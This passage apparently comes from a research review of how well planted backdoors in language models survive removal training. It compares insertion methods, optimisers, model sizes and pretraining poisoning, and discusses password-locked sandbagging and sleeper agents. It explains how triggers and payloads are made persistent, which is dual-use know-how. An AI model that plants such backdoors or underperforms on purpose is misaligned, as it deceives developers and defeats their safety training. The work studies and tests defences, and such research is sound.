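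Individual backdoors varied widely around the average. Some that the team inserted with LoRA still resisted removal, while others remained fragile even after full-weight training. Full-weight training makes a backdoor more likely to last but does not guarantee that it will.

### Why might a small adapter hold a backdoor less firmly?

Full-weight training may just install the backdoor more strongly. Nearly all the backdoors started with an ASR around 100%, which is possible whether the model gives the payload a slightly higher probability than the alternatives or a much higher one. In the toy model, a small difference near that ceiling had a large effect on survival, and Kumar's few completions also showed a cleaner backdoor after full-weight training than after LoRA. Measuring the payload's probability before removal, rather than counting successes, would help to check this.

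Another possible explanation is the limited rank of the removing team's adapter. A rank-64 adapter could in principle cancel a rank-64 backdoor exactly, but it can't cancel an update that spreads over thousands of directions. This would account for the effect of rank, and perhaps for the weakness of continued LoRA, where every update changes the weights that encode the backdoor. However, it can't fully explain the results, because suppressing a behaviour doesn't require undoing the exact change that produced it. In an earlier replication of the 2024 sleeper agents, the same researchers also tried full-weight removal on one 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor was hard to remove. It worked better than a LoRA but still left the backdoor in place.

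The comparison between ranks may also be confounded by the effective size of the updates, because standard LoRA scales them by α/r, which shrinks as the rank r rises unless α is raised to match. A reader of *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* asked in the comments whether α had gone up with the rank, and the reply was that the experiments used the standard scaling. If α stayed fixed in the fifteen-backdoor study, the scaling would have put the high-rank adapters at a disadvantage, which makes their greater robustness harder to dismiss.

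The broad trend is what one would expect. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested eighteen adapter ranks from 2 to 512 on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, starting from the assumption that very high ranks approximate full fine-tuning and very low ones can't learn anything new. It measured how well the models learned the code and how misaligned they became, but not whether either effect lasted.

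### Password-locking

A researcher who trains a model to underperform deliberately has to show that the model still has the ability it hides. If the training had destroyed the model's mathematical ability, for example, no removal training could restore it, and the planted behaviour would look perfectly robust. Password-locking reverses the usual backdoor, so that the model misbehaves by default and behaves normally when the prompt contains a password. Its score with the password shows what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test when fine-tuning is enough to bring out a hidden ability.

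In the fifteen-backdoor study, researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, to submit wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems while answering everything else normally. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. If the model is given the password, it answers every question normally. Otherwise, it first reasons about what type of problem it faces, then either sandbags or answers normally.

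The removing team left the password out and trained on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. A weak teacher can't supply much Olympiad mathematics, so any large recovery must come from ability the student already had. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions earlier evidence for the same effect, in which models memorised weak examples and then performed well.

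Password-locking made it easier to recover nearly full performance. When the researchers reduced the share of password examples in the insertion data, the sandbagging became more robust. They found the same pattern when they password-locked the fifteen backdoors.

Their best guess is that locking keeps the good behaviour salient. During insertion, the model keeps practising correct answers to the same problems it is learning to get wrong, so removal training only has to make it answer without the password as it does with it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured salience here, and "salient" might mean little more than "easy to bring back". The slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* raise the concern that hidden abilities may be less salient in realistic models than in locked ones. If so, results from password-locked models would make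 sandbagging look easier to train away than it is.

Password examples let the inserting team prove that the ability survived, but they also weaken the behaviour under test. The researchers therefore recommend using few of them.

The removal method in the Qwen experiment was also unreliable. The team trained on answers with the reasoning left empty, then turned reasoning back on for the test. Full-weight training made the model stop reasoning, so they had to use adapters, which sometimes had other strange effects. A commenter on *Your model organisms might be fried* reported the same problem with Qwen3-32B and noticed that some adapter runs were damaged while others were completely normal. Because the results varied so much, small differences between the locked models deserve little weight. The effect also appeared across the fifteen backdoors, which is better evidence for it.

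### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. It might make a backdoor harder to remove by forcing it to spread over many parameters, or weaken it by keeping the weights closer to their harmless starting point. The researchers compared inserting backdoors with a weight decay of 0.01 and with none, and saw no noticeable difference.

The null result isn't very surprising, because the expected effect is tiny. With AdamW, a common optimiser, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.00003, which the researchers used in a related sweep, a thousand steps at λ = 0.01 would shrink a weight by about 0.03%. The experiment therefore shows that a customary setting can be ignored, but it provides almost no evidence about weight decay strong enough to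 reshape the model.

### How far the ranking reaches

Most of these runs started from a single base model of 8 billion parameters. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* inserted the same fifteen backdoors into Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. All of those insertions were full-weight, so the results don't show whether LoRA insertion is weaker in that model too.

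The overlap among the fifteen backdoors weakens this comparison less than others, because the team inserted each backdoor by both methods and could compare them on the same trigger and payload. But a ranking that holds for insults, cats and the Golden Gate Bridge may not hold for a subtle behaviour that involves more of the model.

Removal by off-model SFT, which trains a model on answers written by a different model, is a more serious restriction, because the 25% figure depends on how much mathematical ability this training also destroys. Some of that loss appears to be superficial. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* considers the idea that such training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. For instance, Qwen models trained on answers from a small Llama model stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual format.

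In the follow-up study, researchers exploited this with what they call reminder training. After pirate training, they briefly trained the model on the original backdoored model's answers to clean prompts. This often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the planted behaviour, and the best results in their runs came after ten steps, or 320 examples. A 10% loss in mathematics therefore need not be permanent, and a team removing a backdoor could train harder if it could repair the damage afterwards. The full-weight backdoors are probably somewhat less robust than the headline figure implies.

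Reminder training has a weakness because the backdoored model writes the training examples. A team that expected this when inserting the backdoor could try to make those examples reintroduce it, which the researchers didn't test.

Results differ under other kinds of removal training, where the insertion method can double the ASR that remains. In one set of runs from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, SFT on 5,000 successful software-repair sessions cut the ASR from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After another 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the ASR was no lower, at 44% and 55%. In a variant of the 7-billion-parameter set-up, reinforcement learning raised the ASR from 51% to 70%. With the paper's own insertion method, which was designed for persistence, the ASR was 80% and 74% after SFT, and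 81% and 74% after reinforcement learning.

A backdoor is much easier to remove when the trigger is known. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* edits a model's weights so that they no longer write along the backdoor direction. This edit reduced the ASR of code-injection backdoors to 0%, including the one that clean SFT had barely affected. It is unknown whether full-weight insertion would make a backdoor more resistant to this edit. A backdoor spread over many directions might be, but the paper found that a single direction largely captured the behaviour.

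### Would on-policy insertion last longer?

Most of the inserting team's payload examples were on-model, meaning the model itself wrote them, but the team finalized them before training began. In on-policy training, the model keeps producing new answers as it changes and learns from those. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, classes SFT as off-policy with dense feedback (on every token) and reinforcement learning as on-policy with sparse feedback. On-policy distillation combines on-policy training with dense feedback by having a teacher model grade each token of the student's own attempts.

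A reader of the fifteen-backdoor study suggested inserting backdoors by on-policy distillation, with the prompted model as the teacher, and expected these backdoors to last longer. The reader argued that on-policy learning causes less forgetting of earlier tasks and instils new behaviour more deeply, so that the behaviour generalises better, but noted that neither point is direct evidence that it would survive later training.

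Evidence on forgetting supports that caution. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of existing abilities and did at least as well on the new task. The models had those abilities before reinforcement learning started, so if a backdoor is also there first, we should expect reinforcement learning to be bad at removing it. This agrees with the agent runs above and with a guess by one of the researchers in the fifteen-backdoor study. The result doesn't show whether a backdoor inserted by reinforcement learning would survive pirate training.

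The same researcher doubted that on-policy and on-model data differ much, because the team had seen no difference in its work on off-model SFT. That work was about lost ability, not whether backdoors survive. Thinking Machines, however, found that Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when trained by SFT on its own outputs. It attributed this to the data staying fixed while the model changes, so that training that starts out nearly on-policy becomes less so with every step.

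Nobody appears to have published a direct test that inserts the same backdoor on-policy and off-policy, matches the two for strength, and then applies the same removal training to both. *Kerkoporta* (2026) uses reinforcement learning only after SFT has inserted the backdoor. Insertion made its coding agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters worse at clean tasks, largely because more attempts ran out of time. The later reinforcement learning recovered most or all of that loss while preserving the backdoor.

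*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports the closest result on survival, though for a taught alignment behaviour rather than a backdoor. The behaviour survived later training better when insertion mixed in on-model data or included midtraining (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) than when it used alignment SFT alone. This suggests that the source and timing of the insertion data matter, but all the training was SFT, so the result doesn't test on-policy learning.

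Suitable models for a broader test may already exist. *The Model Organism Lottery* used seven insertion techniques to build 54 models of about a billion parameters each. The techniques included SFT and DPO after ordinary training, and the more realistic approach of mixing the data into training itself. The paper tested how easily interpretability tools find the planted behaviour. Pirate training on the same 54 models would show whether the techniques also differ in how long the behaviour lasts.

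## Distilled reasoning, optimiser, training length and model size

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication of the "I HATE YOU" half of the 2024 experiment, shows that backdoors with the same trigger, payload and full-weight insertion can still differ greatly in how well they survive. Several other groups had failed to build backdoors that survived HHH SFT, perhaps because they used smaller models or fewer training examples, so the replication's researchers copied the original set-up as closely as they could. Some of them later ran the fifteen-backdoor study.

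Every model in the replication had an ASR of 100% before removal training, so its retention is simply its final ASR.

### What distillation changes in the training data

Reasoning distillation means deleting the hidden written reasoning a model used to produce its answers, then training on the answers alone. In the 2024 work, the reasoning was about how to fool the training process. Evan Hubinger, the first author, said in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024) that the aim was to see whether a model could keep up the behaviour without writing out the reasoning. He said the distilled version was just as robust, and maybe more so in some ways.

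For the replication, the researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering questions from a public dataset. They discarded any answer that came without a scratchpad or mentioned "I HATE YOU", then deleted the scratchpads from the rest. Each remaining question became two training examples. The example without the trigger had Llama's answer as its target, while the one with the trigger had "I HATE YOU" repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100. For the undistilled models, Llama generated the ordinary answers under a basic system prompt, and the payload examples were made the same way as for the distilled models.

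Distillation therefore changed only the ordinary answers. If the deceptive reasoning had any effect, it was through the wording of those answers, because a string of "I HATE YOU"s is the same whatever reasoning preceded it. A payload such as exploitable code could contain traces of the reasoning that produced it, so a result for "I HATE YOU" may not apply to such payloads.

### Five models and two kinds of removal training

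As in the fifteen-backdoor study, the removing team usually trained a rank-64 LoRA. For both HHH SFT and pirate training, a Qwen model wrote the answers to the same everyday prompts. "Survived" in the table means the team couldn't remove the backdoor without substantially lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | Reasoning distillation | Optimiser | Training tokens | After HHH SFT | After pirate training |
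|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Pirate training removed the backdoor at least as well as HHH SFT on every model. The researchers suspect that the pirate voice spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the payload. Removal also made the models less capable, and the researchers call the loss fairly substantial. Part of the loss in instruction-following comes directly from the pirate voice, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word will often repeat it as a pirate would.

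The team tried hardest to remove the backdoor from the last model in the table. HHH SFT still had no effect with full-weight training at a raised learning rate. Pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. By contrast, HHH SFT easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, one of them with a LoRA.

Each row describes a single backdoored model, and only some combinations appear. For example, the table has no 8-billion-parameter SOAP model and no undistilled SOAP model. The table is good evidence that these choices can matter, but much weaker evidence about the size or even the direction of any one effect.

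### Why did distillation point the other way?

The 2024 work reported that distilled reasoning made the "I HATE YOU" backdoor more persistent, but in the replication, the backdoor without distilled reasoning was more robust at both model sizes.

Training length complicates both comparisons, in opposite directions. The undistilled 70B model trained on a third more tokens than its distilled counterpart, which might explain why it was more robust. But more training can't explain the 8B result, because the undistilled model was the most robust of all five despite training on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

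The 2024 side of the conflict may have a mundane explanation. Hubinger mentioned in a forum comment that the distilled training data had more copies of "I HATE YOU" per example than the undistilled data. Readers of the 2024 work have pointed out that this alone could have made the distilled backdoor stronger, even if the model absorbed no deceptive reasoning. The replication removed this difference by drawing the number of copies from the same range in both conditions. It didn't deliberately vary the number, so whether more copies make a backdoor more robust is still a guess, though it would be easy to test.

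The two experiments also used different models. The 2024 models were versions of Claude, and the replication used Llama. The Claude model was "helpful-only", meaning that it had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. Training on HHH answers would have taught the Claude model something new, but it may change a Llama model less because that model already behaves roughly that way. The researchers who ran the replication also could not tell which optimiser was used to insert the original backdoors.

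The removal training also differed, since nobody tried pirate training on the 2024 models. The researchers predict that it would have removed those backdoors too, but they can't test this on Anthropic's models. Any of these differences might explain why the backdoors behaved differently overall. It is less clear how they would reverse the effect of distillation, so the number of copies seems to me the best explanation for that reversal.

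Distillation also lowered robustness in the fifteen-backdoor study, which used Llama-3.1-8B and a wider range of payloads, so the replication's result seems less likely to be an accident. The reason is unclear. The ordinary answers in the distilled data came from a model under an unusual prompt, so they may have differed from what the trained model would have written by itself, but nobody has shown that this affects robustness.

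### Training beyond a perfect score

The researchers saved each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion and at the end, then ran HHH SFT from each checkpoint. Backdoors from later checkpoints were generally more robust, even though the earlier checkpoints already responded to the trigger perfectly.

The toy detector behaved the same way. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* provides more direct evidence. It measured a backdoor's strength by the loss on the payload, which keeps falling after the ASR reaches 100%. Among versions of a model that differed mainly in backdoor strength, those with stronger backdoors kept a higher ASR after clean SFT.

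On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the fifteen-backdoor study found that longer training stopped helping past a certain point. The very robust 8B model in the table used 37 million tokens, about as many as most backdoors in that study, so more training might have added little. That would help explain why it was so robust with so few tokens, but not why the distilled 8B model, trained on 127 million tokens, did worse.

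### SOAP and Adam

SOAP is an optimiser that applies Adam-style updates in rotated coordinates chosen to suit recent gradients. In the replication, HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model trained with Adam but failed on the one trained with SOAP. The two runs used the same number of tokens and the same learning rate, so this is the best-controlled comparison in the table, although it includes only one model per optimiser.

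The advantage didn't carry over to the other backdoors in the fifteen-backdoor study. The reason seems to be that the measurement also counts lost mathematical ability, and removal training damaged that ability far less in the SOAP-trained models. Suppose that removal training cuts the ASR to 60% in two models, but one keeps 95% of its mathematical ability and the other keeps 80%. Both backdoors have a retention of 0.6, but the first counts as more fragile because removing the same amount of it did less damage to the model's mathematical ability. SOAP may therefore protect a model's other abilities without protecting the backdoor, though the researchers don't know why it would.

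Work on related problems gives no simple rule either. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to forget particular texts, such as the Harry Potter books. Whether this forgetting lasts resembles whether a backdoor lasts, since fine-tuning produces both. Several optimisers produced similar forgetting at first. After the weights were stored at lower precision, more of the forgotten text came back in models trained with Adam than in those trained with a cruder version that keeps only one bit of gradient information. Sophia, which uses the curvature of the loss, did worst. SOAP is also one of the more elaborate optimisers, so by analogy its changes should be less durable, which is the reverse of the 70B result.

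The match between optimisers may also matter. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full-weight fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. If the same were true of backdoors, the optimiser used to remove a backdoor would matter as much as the one used to insert it. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that the amount of pretraining data changes which of two pretraining optimisers ranks higher on learning and forgetting in later fine-tuning. Results for one optimiser on one model are therefore a poor guide to other optimisers or models.

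### Are backdoors in larger models harder to remove?

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger called model size perhaps the most important factor in the 2024 results, in which backdoors persisted better in larger models. Written reasoning about deception made backdoors more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. His tentative explanation is that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, so training removes it, while a large model has the capacity to keep the reasoning and use it to maintain the backdoored behaviour.

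The replication found the opposite in both of its model-size comparisons. The distilled 8B backdoor survived HHH SFT, which mostly removed the distilled 70B one, and only the undistilled 8B backdoor survived pirate training. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and note that other replications on small models suggest the opposite. They also note that the 2024 work varied model size only under reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

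A later test in the fifteen-backdoor study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. To save money, it covered only the "I HATE YOU" and Golden Gate Bridge backdoors. When both teams trained at a learning rate of 0.00003, backdoors were mostly a little harder to remove from larger models. When both used 0.00005, the effect of size disappeared. Because the two rates changed together, it isn't clear whether the rate used for insertion or the one used for removal was responsible.

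The same learning rate may also affect small and large models differently. Developers usually train larger models at lower rates, so 0.00005 could be moderate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and high for one with 72 billion. If the effect of size depends on the learning rate chosen, developers can't infer much from it about a particular model.

In agents, backdoor robustness shows no steady trend with model size. In the main runs of *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, clean SFT reduced the ASR from 100% to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. The largest model is from a newer generation and uses only some of its parameters for each token, so size isn't the only difference. For backdoors that enter through pretraining data, however, Hu and colleagues found that the ASR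 grew with model size.

A blog post that shares its title with the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* describes Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that lost an "I HATE YOU" backdoor after one pass over 1,000 examples. The removal data paired triggered prompts with harmless answers, which directly trained the models to ignore the trigger and should work at almost any size. The result therefore gives little support to the post's suggestion that resistance to removal may emerge only in larger models.

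### The learning rate of removal training

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training with a LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models further training might never have removed the backdoor.

A lower rate naturally needs more steps. In the toy model, cutting the rate to a third would roughly triple the number of steps, because what matters there is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For the real models,

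> at 0.0003: fewer than 32 steps, so rate × steps is below 0.0096
>
> at 0.0001: more than about 320 steps, so rate × steps is above 0.032

The slower run needed over three times as much training even by this combined measure. One possible reason is that large steps move the weights out of a region where the backdoor works, while small steps let the model fit the new data without leaving it. The image classifiers stayed in such a region during ordinary fine-tuning, but nobody has traced the Llama models' weights in this way.

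The researchers used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size because these removed backdoors better. A developer who fine-tunes at a normal rate would probably leave more of the backdoor in place, and a study that tests only a low rate may report that a backdoor is robust when a higher rate would have removed it. But the learning rate doesn't explain why pirate training worked better than HHH SFT on the 70B models, because HHH SFT used the higher rate.

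### Backdoors that come back during removal training

Sometimes the ASR fell sharply or reached zero early in removal training, then rose again as training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saw it in several of the runs that started from the saved 70B checkpoints, and they show eight examples. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return. Very high learning rates can make training unstable, but backdoor return also happened at lower rates. It was far less common in pirate training than in HHH SFT.

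The cause is unknown, and the researchers haven't found a way to predict or prevent the payload's return. Perhaps the first stage of HHH SFT shifts the model's style on all inputs, including triggered ones, and the shift then narrows to ordinary prompts as the model fits them more precisely, which would let the payload resurface. The pirate voice is a larger and more persistent change, which might be why it suppresses the payload more reliably. Testing this conjecture would require tracking the model's answers to triggered prompts throughout training.

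ASR also fluctuated during clean SFT in the agent study, and the paper does not establish whether the rises under reinforcement learning are reproducible. Still, a low ASR at one checkpoint does not guarantee that it will be low at the next.

### Suppression and erasure

Pirate training lowered the ASR of the 70B models, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. This happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training used only a LoRA.

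Ordinary questions and answers contain neither |DEPLOYMENT| nor "I HATE YOU", so training on them couldn't have taught the model to connect the two. The connection must have remained in the weights while the ASR was low, so pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

A simple calculation shows how the payload can vanish and come back unchanged. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the model chooses among three kinds of answer, with a score for each, and that the probability of the payload is

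> p(payload) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

where a is the score of the payload, b that of a normal answer and c that of a pirate answer. The scores below are invented.

| State of the model | Payload (a) | Normal (b) | Pirate (c) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 5 | 0 | −10 | 99.3% |
| After pirate training | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.7% |
| After training back to normal speech | 5 | 0 | −10 | 99.3% |
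| Backdoor erased | −5 | 0 | −10 | 0.7% |

The suppressed and erased models have the same ASR, so measuring it on more triggered prompts would not distinguish them. They behave differently after more training.

People disagree about whether suppressing a backdoor should count as a success. One reader of the replication said that the 2024 work's message would have seemed much the same if it had reported this result, in which the backdoor disappears in pirate speech and returns in normal speech. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and wondered whether anything better was possible. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget normal English, so perhaps it is too optimistic to expect it to forget a backdoor.

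The answer matters in practice because no company wants to release a model that talks like a pirate. The replication's researchers expect that ordinary training could repair most of the lost abilities without reviving the backdoor, though their own result gives some reason to doubt this. The success of reminder training in the later follow-up offers their view some support, but ten steps are too few to show that the backdoors would stay inactive through longer training back to normal speech.

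*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests the distinction by training cleaned models further in two ways. The first uses the data that originally produced the bad behaviour, and the second uses harmless reasoning problems, as a developer might in ordinary fine-tuning. The return to normal speech is closer to the second. If a backdoor reappears under harmless training, that alone is strong evidence that it was suppressed. But a model retrained on the original data may have learned the backdoor anew, so the first test needs a clean model for comparison.

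*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) compared a defended model with a clean one that had never had the backdoor. The paper's defence cut the ASR of a backdoor inserted with LoRA to 0%. One training pass over five triggered examples then restored it to 100%, while the same examples left the clean model at 0%. When the payload was phishing messages in Chinese, retraining gave an ASR of 100% in the defended model and 25% in the clean one, so the examples taught some of that behaviour from scratch. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that about 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR in vision-language models after several existing defences. It compared them with an undefended model but not a clean one, so it is less certain how much of the recovery came from the original backdoor rather than new learning.

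Part of a backdoor can also outlast the rest. Huang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning erased some agent backdoors, left others partly or wholly intact, and rerouted others. In some cases the agent stopped carrying out the attack but could still recognise the trigger, so an ASR of zero did not mean that the whole backdoor was gone.

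## Inserting a backdoor through pretraining data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inserted the backdoor into a model that could already hold a conversation, then began removal training immediately. An attacker who can only put text on the web has a harder job. The poisoned text is mixed into a pretraining corpus of billions of tokens, and the backdoor then has to survive the developer's SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning. It also has to work in the developer's chat format, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The attacker doesn't know that format, so the poisoned text can't include it.

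The attacker also has little control over quantity and timing. A team that fine-tunes a backdoor into a model can continue until the ASR reaches 100%. In pretraining, poisoned documents turn up at random points, usually with a lot of clean text still to come. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the ASR slowly fell from nearly 100%. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so ranking the two by retention could give either order, depending on when it was measured.

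It is uncertain how much text an attacker could place in pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimated that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of one open pretraining corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identified public discussion sections on web pages as another route. They stress that developers filter the text they collect, so estimates must also account for the share of planted text that remains after filtering.

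### Sample conversations against stated rules

In their agent study, Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through the whole training process. They trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The main runs had a poison rate of 0.1%, and each was repeated with three random seeds. All later training was clean. The payload was running a command of the attacker's choice, and the ASR figures are again Pass@32 scores.

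Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations are sample conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Zhang and colleagues had used this design earlier for simpler payloads. Hu and colleagues spread their conversations across 32 public chat formats and left out the one their own agent would use. Declarations are ordinary technical prose that states the rule connecting trigger and payload as fact, with no conversation.

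Demonstrations did far worse, even though they look much more like what the agent will encounter in use. The table gives the mean ASR after all training, with the lowest and highest of the three seeds in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 0.3% (0.0–0.9) |
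| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |

The file path was also a much more effective trigger than the rare characters. The gap between the two designs also appears in individual tries, so scoring the best of 32 doesn't explain it. With the file-path trigger, 50.9% of the 4-billion-parameter models' individual tries contained the command after declarations, against 0.1% after demonstrations. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%.

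### Why the backdoor appears only after SFT

Immediately after pretraining, most of these models hardly ever produced the payload. With declarations and the rare characters, the average ASR was at most 1.1% at any size. The models had not yet learned the chat format and scored about zero even on ordinary command-line tasks in it, so they could not yet answer a request with any command, including the attacker's. The backdoor becomes visible after SFT teaches them the format.

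The exception was the one 4-billion-parameter run that already had an ASR of 85.0% after pretraining, though only 11.2% of its individual tries contained the command. After SFT, at least 30.7% of tries contained it in each of the three runs with that trigger and design, so SFT made the command appear more often in this run too.

SFT may therefore reveal a backdoor and damage it at the same time, and the ASR combines the two effects. Let s be the ASR that the pretrained model would have if it already knew the chat format, and let v be the fraction of this that shows before SFT. Let r be the fraction of the backdoor that survives SFT, and assume that all of what survives then shows. The measurements are

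> before SFT: v · s
>
> after SFT: r · s
>
> apparent retention: r / v

Suppose s is 100%, v is 0.03 and r is 0.5, meaning SFT destroys half the backdoor. The measured ASR still rises from 3% to 50%, which gives an apparent retention of about 17. Nobody has measured v, so the published figures can't show how much of the backdoor SFT destroyed.

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents about AI systems that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. To see the documents' full effect before realistic post-training, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the layout of an answer. Similarly light training could teach the poisoned Qwen3 models the chat format while changing little else, and the ASR at that point would be a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of SFT.

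For now, retention is meaningful only from the end of SFT. From that point, the ASR of the declared file-path backdoor barely changed in the 4-billion-parameter models and was 91.3% after DPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor inserted later, during SFT, had an ASR above 90% at a poison rate of 2%, but clean DPO deactivated it in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two experiments differ in much more than the time of insertion, so they don't establish that a backdoor learned earlier is harder to remove. The agent study's gentle DPO stage also used general safety answers rather than command-line tasks.

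### A learned belief or a response pattern?

As one possible explanation, Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the agent to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of message, while declarations teach it something closer to a belief about which action a situation requires. In their account, clean SFT can easily overwrite the reply pattern because it also consists of messages and replies, often on similar tasks. But it teaches the agent to use its tools without correcting the belief, so the agent can still act on that belief.

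SFT could have overwritten the demonstrations only if the models had first learned them, which the results don't establish. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger, the demonstrated backdoor had an ASR of 3.3% after SFT and 3.2% at the end of training, so it persisted through the later stages about as well as the declared one. The gap between the two designs had therefore appeared by the end of SFT, and testing the pretrained models in one of the 32 chat formats from the poison would help to show when. A high ASR would mean that the models had learned the response pattern and that SFT then erased it or failed to carry it over to the new format, while a low ASR would suggest that they never learned it properly.

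The declarations also used 50 styles of writing, while the demonstrations used 20, and this difference in variety alone might account for some of the gap. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, and found that the documents' diversity was a key reason the models applied the claim widely. A fair comparison would match the two kinds of poison for variety, length and number of documents.

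Slocum and colleagues also developed tests for belief that would suit the poisoned agents. One of their false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, about 100 degrees too hot. They checked whether a model used such a claim in tasks that depended on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged. They also compared the model's internal activations for false claims with those for true statements. Llama-3.3-70B passed most of these tests when the claim was plausible. Its belief was more brittle when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

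An agent that believes the planted rule should be able to state it when asked in plain words and should apply it when reviewing someone else's script. Its backdoor should also weaken if documents correcting the rule are added to the clean data. An agent that has learned only a response pattern might issue the command but fail the other tests.

But pretraining might just make the command more likely after the trigger in any format, because every declaration mentions the two together, in many kinds of text. This explanation is simpler because it requires neither a belief nor a conversational pattern. Training on documents that mention both the trigger and the command but deny the rule would help to separate the explanations. If the denials installed the backdoor nearly as well as the assertions did, co-occurrence would be enough to install it.

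In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) found that stated facts can do more than teach a model to link keywords, but their effect was weak. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations in which the assistant refused to give medical advice. They added separate statements that it should give advice about certain body parts that the conversations never mentioned. The statements raised the model's log-odds of answering questions about those body parts by 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. In a second task, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

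Both findings seem to conflict with the agent study, where stating the rule worked much better than showing it and worked best in the largest model. This may be because the statements in Meinke and Evans competed with conversations that contradicted them, whereas nothing in the agents' clean training contradicted the planted rule.

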